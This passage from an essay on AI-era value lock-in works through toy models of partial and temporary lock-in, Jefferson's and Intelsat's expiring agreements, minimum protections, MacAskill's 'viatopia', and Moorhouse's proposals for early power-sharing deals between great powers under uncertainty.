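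Either plan could be a lock-in. A government that fixed a few basic protections for everyone might resemble the safety-focused plan, and a group that staked everything on its own moral theory might resemble the upside-focused one. So whether a particular lock-in is worth the risk can depend on the choice of scale, though that choice doesn't favour lock-in in general.

Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer to give linear views more weight mainly when all the options are better than extinction, and even then this can go too far. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless too. A society 99% confident that value has a ceiling could then give up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of something much better.

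MacAskill and Assadi describe a similar runaway effect. Suppose that on one view the best uses of resources are a thousand times as good as typical ones, and on another they are a hundred thousand times as good. It would be hard to justify being a hundred times more confident in the first view, so the second would dominate the average across views. A still more extreme view would dominate that one, and so on, until the average might not be finite. Wilkinson's objection to expected value would then apply to moral uncertainty as well as to forecasts.

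Linear views may also deserve less weight than Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest. They acknowledge that, before knowing what the universe is like, someone with an unbounded view would most want influence in worlds where far more value can be created than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. If people with different moral views could trade influence, those with unbounded views might give up nearly all their influence over our world for more influence in those worlds. Decisions about lock-in here would then mostly follow bounded views, and a safe but modest future would look much better.

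## Locking in a part, for a time, or by agreement

In most of the models so far, society chooses between fixing all of its values forever and fixing none of them. Real proposals are usually more limited. A society could lock in its values for one region of space and leave the rest open, or agree on rules that lapse after twenty years.

### Locking in a share of resources

Suppose a share *f* of all resources follows locked-in values and the rest stays open. The locked-in values are near-optimal with chance *p*, and the open part ends up using its resources ideally with chance *q*. The two outcomes are independent, and a part that fails produces nothing. This model and its numbers are illustrative.

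If value is linear in resources, the expected value is *pf* + *q*(1 − *f*). Each extra unit of locked-in resources changes this by the same amount, so society should lock in everything if *p* is above *q* and nothing if *p* is below *q*. A mixture is as good as either extreme only when *p* equals *q*.

With a square-root curve, the expected value is:

*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)√*f* + (1 − *p*)*q*√(1 − *f*)

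The three terms cover the cases where both parts succeed, only the locked-in part does, and only the open part does. The best share satisfies:

*f*/(1 − *f*) = [*p*(1 − *q*)/((1 − *p*)*q*)]²

If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4, the bracket is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375, and the best *f* is about 0.12. Society should therefore lock in about an eighth of its resources, even though it thinks its present values are only half as likely to succeed as an open future. The table keeps *q* at 0.4.

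| *p* | Best share to lock in | Expected value | Value of the better extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.405 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.422 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.499 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 0.634 | 0.600 |

Mixing helps most when the two courses are about equally promising. When they aren't, the gain is small, and a poorly chosen mixture can eliminate it. When *p* is 0.2, for example, an even split is worth 0.39, less than leaving everything open.

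The best share to lock in grows with curvature, because concave value favors safer choices. For *p* = 0.2, the share rises from under 1% at γ = 0.2 to 23% at γ = 0.8, and never exceeds 27%. If value is convex, society should again lock in everything or nothing.

Assuming independence makes locking in look better than it is, because *p* and *q* tend to rise and fall together. In the earlier example, good values were equally likely to be easy or hard to find, so *p* averaged 0.31 and *q* averaged 0.4. If these chances were independent, the best share to lock in would be 31%. Accounting for the link between *p* and *q* lowers it to 22%, because the locked-in part is less likely to succeed when the open part fails.

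A failed lock-in that does harm has a much larger effect. Suppose the harm is proportional to the resources under lock-in, and would reach −0.5 if lock-in covered everything. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.4, the best share to lock in falls from 12% to about 1%. The model also assumes that the two parts leave each other alone, but a regime with an eighth of all resources might still threaten or conquer its neighbours.

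### Commitments that expire

The best-known argument for putting an end date on laws comes from the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789). Jefferson thought that one generation has no right to bind another. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Thomas Jefferson*, he compared two generations to two independent nations, with no authority over them except the law of nature. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is an act of force.

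Jefferson based the 19-year limit on death rates. Madison's reply, printed in *Jefferson: Political Writings* (1999), restates the argument: most of the adults alive at any moment will be dead within 19 years, so their majority can't bind anyone after that. Jefferson's rule therefore sets no end date for a society whose members live indefinitely, which is where lock-in is most worrying. Such a society would need another reason to reopen its laws, such as the arrival of new members who never agreed to them.

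The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises one of Madison's objections, that the living owe the dead a debt for the improvements they benefit from, including the Constitution itself. This seems a fair point about inherited public works and the loans that paid for them, but it is a much weaker defence of permanent values, since a debt can be paid off.

MacAskill revives Jefferson's proposal in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He suggests that major new laws and institutions include reauthorisation clauses, so that they end unless people renew them. He finds this especially compelling for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space.

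The period could last 20 calendar years or end once society has carried out a certain amount of computation. If AI produced a century of progress each decade, a law with a 19-year term would stay in force through 190 years' worth of change. Measuring the period in computation would avoid this, but whoever owned the most computers could make it end sooner.

Giving a lock-in an end date adds value only in some models. In the two-state model, a lock-in that ended after 100 years had the same threshold as a permanent one, because society then went back to drifting. A temporary lock-in is more useful if it protects a later, better-informed choice.

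The model of waiting can show how much temporary rules might help. In that model, a society with a *p* of 0.3 learned gradually while running a yearly risk of losing its choice to erosion or a rival. At a risk of 5% a year, waiting had an expected value of 0.30, hardly more than immediate lock-in. If temporary rules cut the risk to 1%, the society could study for 33 years and expect 0.49. Even if the rules also halved the speed of learning, it could expect 0.38.

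However, the rules have to end on time. If a future under interim authorities who refuse to give up power would be worth nothing, the full benefit disappears once the chance of refusal exceeds about 38%.

People may also start fighting over what comes next before the rules expire. In a 2026 Forethought paper on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse warns that two powers with a fixed-term deal might race for the stronger bargaining position as the end approaches, and the original deal might then collapse. If racing raised the risk in the example to 10% a year for the last three years, the temporary lock-in would be worth 0.37 instead of 0.49. That is still better than no lock-in, but a longer or more violent race could easily make it worse than none. A random end date would remove the final rush, though each side might keep racing at a lower level throughout.

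### Intelsat's interim agreements

One temporary arrangement between governments did work roughly as planned. The international organisation Intelsat built the first global communications satellite network. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), came into force in August 1964.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains that the United States wanted a deal quickly and on favourable terms, and that its partners accepted one in return for a promise to renegotiate. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed some votes from its allies.

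The agreements required a negotiating conference after five years, according to an account in the COMSAT History Project. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40%, and COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system, lost that role.

The strongest member had therefore promised to accept worse terms later, and did. This is encouraging, because Moorhouse's other worry about fixed-term deals is that the new terms will favour whoever has become stronger. But Intelsat was an easy case, because the United States had joined largely to win friends during the Cold War, and controlling telephone satellites could not have allowed anyone to take over the world.

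Jefferson's laws would lapse at the deadline unless renewed, whereas Intelsat's deadline only started a negotiation, and its interim rules lasted over eight years. Automatic expiry gives more power to people who would gain from having no rules. If old rules continue until everyone agrees on new ones, those who benefit from the old rules can stall. MacAskill's draft plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat and is meant to avoid locking in major decisions, but any such plan needs one of these defaults or something between them.

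### Minimum protections

A society could also permanently forbid the worst outcomes and leave everything else open. In the static model, an open future was worth V = *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*, where *d* was the value of a failed one. Suppose permanent protections raise the value of failure from *d* to *m*, but also rule out some excellent futures and so reduce *q* to *q*′. They are worth having when:

*q*′ > (V − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

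This is the static threshold with the protected future in place of lock-in. For example, if *q* is 0.1 and failures average −0.1 because a few are terrible, V is 0.01. Protections that raised the average failure to 0 would then be worth having even if they cut the chance of a near-best future from 10% to just over 1%. If failures already averaged 0 and the protections raised them only to 0.05, *q*′ would have to stay above about 5%.

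So minimum protections can be worth very large sacrifices, provided they prevent terrible futures rather than merely improve mediocre ones. Choosing them also takes less moral knowledge than choosing a full set of values. People who disagree about the ideal society can often agree that nobody should be tortured.

These protections can still leave something out. Rules that protect every human might not cover digital minds, and a permanent definition of who counts would be very hard to correct. The protections also need an enforcer powerful enough to stop anyone from ever breaking them. In the example with failures at −0.1, suppose *q* stayed at 0.1, but the enforcer might become a tyranny worth −0.5. The protections would then be worth having only if the chance of tyranny was below 15%.

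Some limited rules protect the ability to choose later. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to resources there. This would leave open who should own the stars and what they are for, by stopping one company or country from deciding first.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

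Society could also fix a process for choosing values. The classic proposal is the "long reflection". The Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, defined this as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately valuable (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). Society might complete it before making an irreversible decision such as spreading to the stars.

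Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) generalises the idea. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a stage on the way to a near-best future. A society can reach this stage before anyone knows what that future should look like. He compares such a society to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and "protopianism", which tackles urgent problems one at a time. He argues that past utopias mostly look dreadful to later generations, and that solving problems one at a time gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

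His provisional list of what a viatopia needs starts with things that would help a society pursue any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help it choose well. People should be willing and able to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and a wide variety of futures should remain possible.

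MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, in a footnote to the EA Forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* On the value scale, that means *V* is at least 0.5. If every failure is worth 0, *q* must also be at least 0.5, and if failures are worth −0.5, it must be at least two thirds. MacAskill's estimate for the future as a whole is 5–10%, so a viatopia would be at least five times as good in expectation. If a failed lock-in is worth 0, a viatopia would need a *p* above 0.5 to justify locking in its values.

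### What a process has to fix

MacAskill's last condition for a viatopia is that people can't easily overturn its structures. So even a society that wants to keep every option open has to lock something in. At a minimum, it has to decide who takes part, how they settle disagreements, when the process ends and who enforces the rules in the meantime. Each of these decisions can affect the outcome, as in the earlier case of votes for digital minds.

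The process also needs a way to judge which arguments are better. Commenting on MacAskill's post, Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about this. He thinks that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that they adopt moral views partly to gain status. He thinks success would probably require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was so convincing that everyone accepted it.

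AI may not remove this difficulty. Torges points out that a person who hands their decisions to an AI still has to choose which AI. One might follow the person's current values, another the values they would come to hold after reflection, and another the moral facts, even if the person disliked those facts. An AI can describe what each would do, but it can't tell the person which to trust without assuming which of these should guide their decisions.

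Nozick's "meta-utopia", which MacAskill mentions as a possible viatopia, would have many communities pursuing different ideals. People could leave any community, and none could impose its ideal on the others. This arrangement seems to fix very little, but somebody would have to enforce the right to leave and decide how it applied to children, or to digital minds designed never to want to leave.

Markets have a similar problem. One commenter proposed competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, as a route to a good future. Toby Ord replied that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that one person could be rich and eight billion miserable at that point. A good outcome might first require a radical redistribution, which the market can't bring about by itself.

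Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. The answer depends on how many things people have to get right in each case. A fixed list of values that depends on ten moral questions, with an 80% chance of getting each one right, has an 11% chance of being entirely right. A process that depends on five decisions, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, has a 59% chance. That advantage shrinks quickly if the decisions are harder than they look. At 64% each, the process would do no better than the list, unless it could also correct its own rules.

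### Deals that depend on shared uncertainty

Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the usual reason for waiting, that people will know more later, is sometimes a reason to act early. Two people can insure each other against lightning only while neither knows whose house it will strike. Similarly, some agreements about the world after an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) are possible only before anyone knows how it will turn out. These agreements are possible even if the parties agree about the odds.

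Moorhouse describes deals about who gets how much, deals about how much there will be in total, and deals about which moral or theoretical view turns out to be right.

His main example of a deal about shares involves the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same amount. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agreed to split everything evenly, each could have 5,000.

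If one side's chance of winning is P, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4P). Both sides would accept an even split if P is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, some deal still benefits both, but it has to be uneven. At 99%, the favourite would demand at least 91% of the total.

Moorhouse measures the gain from a deal as the 10,000 units minus both sides' certainty equivalents. This surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning and 879 at 99%. He proves that delay reduces it on average. For example, the surplus is about 8,409 when one side has an 80% chance of winning. If news is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%, the average surplus falls to about 7,685. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it enough to make an early deal better for both.

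The size of these gains depends heavily on the logarithm, which is more concave than any of the curves considered so far. With square-root value, the same even gamble is worth about 2,550 units, and both sides would accept an even split only if P was between about 30% and 70%. With linear value, the gamble is worth slightly more than 5,000 units, so splitting gains nothing unless the struggle would be destructive. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill similarly prefers 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it, though the two are equally good if value is linear.

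An outsider might favour the deal for other reasons. Moorhouse argues that a world with two powers leaves more room for comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. In the partial lock-in model, an observer who used a square-root curve and gave each power an independent 40% chance of having good values would score the split at 0.50 and a takeover by either power at 0.40.

### Trading across possible worlds

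People who value wealth differently can both gain from a deal about the total amount of resources. In Moorhouse's example, Annie values resources linearly and Bob logarithmically. Each will have 100 units if the economy expands enormously and 10 if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 if it expands, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it doesn't. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5.

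Deals like this would give people with linear values more control over the largest futures. Anyone who shares those values will welcome that, but someone who thinks such people are reckless may prefer no deal, even though both parties agreed to it.

In an example of a moral deal, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the total view in population ethics is right, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally whether or not it is right. Each starts with 50 units of resources in either case. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if the total view is right, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and her expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040.

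Ava can't much more than double her impact, because Ben has only as much to sell as she already owns. With many trading partners, she could concentrate all her wealth in the 10% case. Her impact would then grow at most tenfold, even if she thought resources would do a trillion times as much good there.

Someone has to decide whether the total view is right. Moorhouse suggests the two parties could agree in advance on a future AI model, the wording of the question, a date and tests of the model's fairness. The model could also void the deal if it reached no clear answer. This seems workable for a mathematical conjecture, but for a moral question the choice of model may largely determine the answer, as Torges's argument about handing over decisions implies.

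### Making the agreements hold

No higher authority can enforce a deal between two great powers, and the threat of sanctions means little once one of them can take everything. Suppose each side has to stand down to keep the agreement, so a side that is cheated ends up with 1 unit. With even odds and logarithmic value, each side should sign only if it is at least 54% sure that the other will comply. With square-root value, the threshold is 71%.

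Moorhouse considers several ways to create that confidence. The two powers could grow in step, with each retaliating against small violations. This works only if each can observe the other's strength and no single violation is decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences for a similar reason, since a country that remains vulnerable has less to gain from cheating. But a country might develop the decisive technology in secret.

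AI could allow stronger commitments. Each side could install systems that would retaliate automatically, or even damage their own side if that side broke the terms. The two could also build a joint force controlled by AI systems that enforce the treaty. Inspectors would have to verify that the systems worked this way, and leaders may not want to rely on something so strange and untested. Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

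Private deals face a legal problem instead. If governments auction the resources of space, people can stake money they already have. If governments give the resources away, people's present wealth may be tiny by comparison, so they would have to promise future income. Courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If nobody can trade the resources, people could trade only political influence, and most democracies ban the sale of votes.

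### Caps, tests and escape clauses

The main objection to early deals is that people may sign them before they understand what they are giving up. Moorhouse's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake could be permanent if AI had replaced human labour, because people couldn't earn their wealth back.

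He suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, and restricting what winners can do with their gains. An impartial body could also void deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. It would have to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck, since the loser of any bet will wish they hadn't made it.

A cap on stakes is simpler. If nobody can commit more than 10% of their future resources, nobody can lose more than that. The cap also limits the benefits, since Ben could sell Ava only 5 of his 50 units and her gain would fall by nine tenths. That loss may still be acceptable, given how little anyone knows about these deals. Moorhouse would gradually allow the most promising deals. He is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between major powers, although he thinks those deals are the hardest to achieve.

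OscarD, a reader of his EA Forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, wanted a different kind of agreement. He worried that two rival powers spreading through space might threaten each other, fight or waste resources in competition. He would prefer them to build one superintelligence together, either giving each some influence over its decisions or having it follow a process of moral reflection that both accept. If each side thinks reflection has a 70% chance of proving it right, both would prefer reflection to an even chance of winning a race, although they can't both be right. But if the shared system's reflection went wrong, no independent power would be left to object. Michael Dickens replied that countries able to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely.

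Owen Cotton-Barratt took the idea of escape clauses further, suggesting that future judges wise enough to void a bad deal could also work out most of its terms. People today would fix only general principles of exchange and trust their successors to interpret them fairly. He suspects that wise deals would look quite different from any that Moorhouse describes.

This would lock in much less, and people wouldn't have to set detailed terms for a world they don't understand. But a deal about shares is valuable because it protects whoever turns out to be weaker, and the stronger side may control the interpreters by the time the principles are interpreted. A country that might lose the race could reasonably accept Cotton-Barratt's approach for most of the agreement and still insist on its minimum share in writing.
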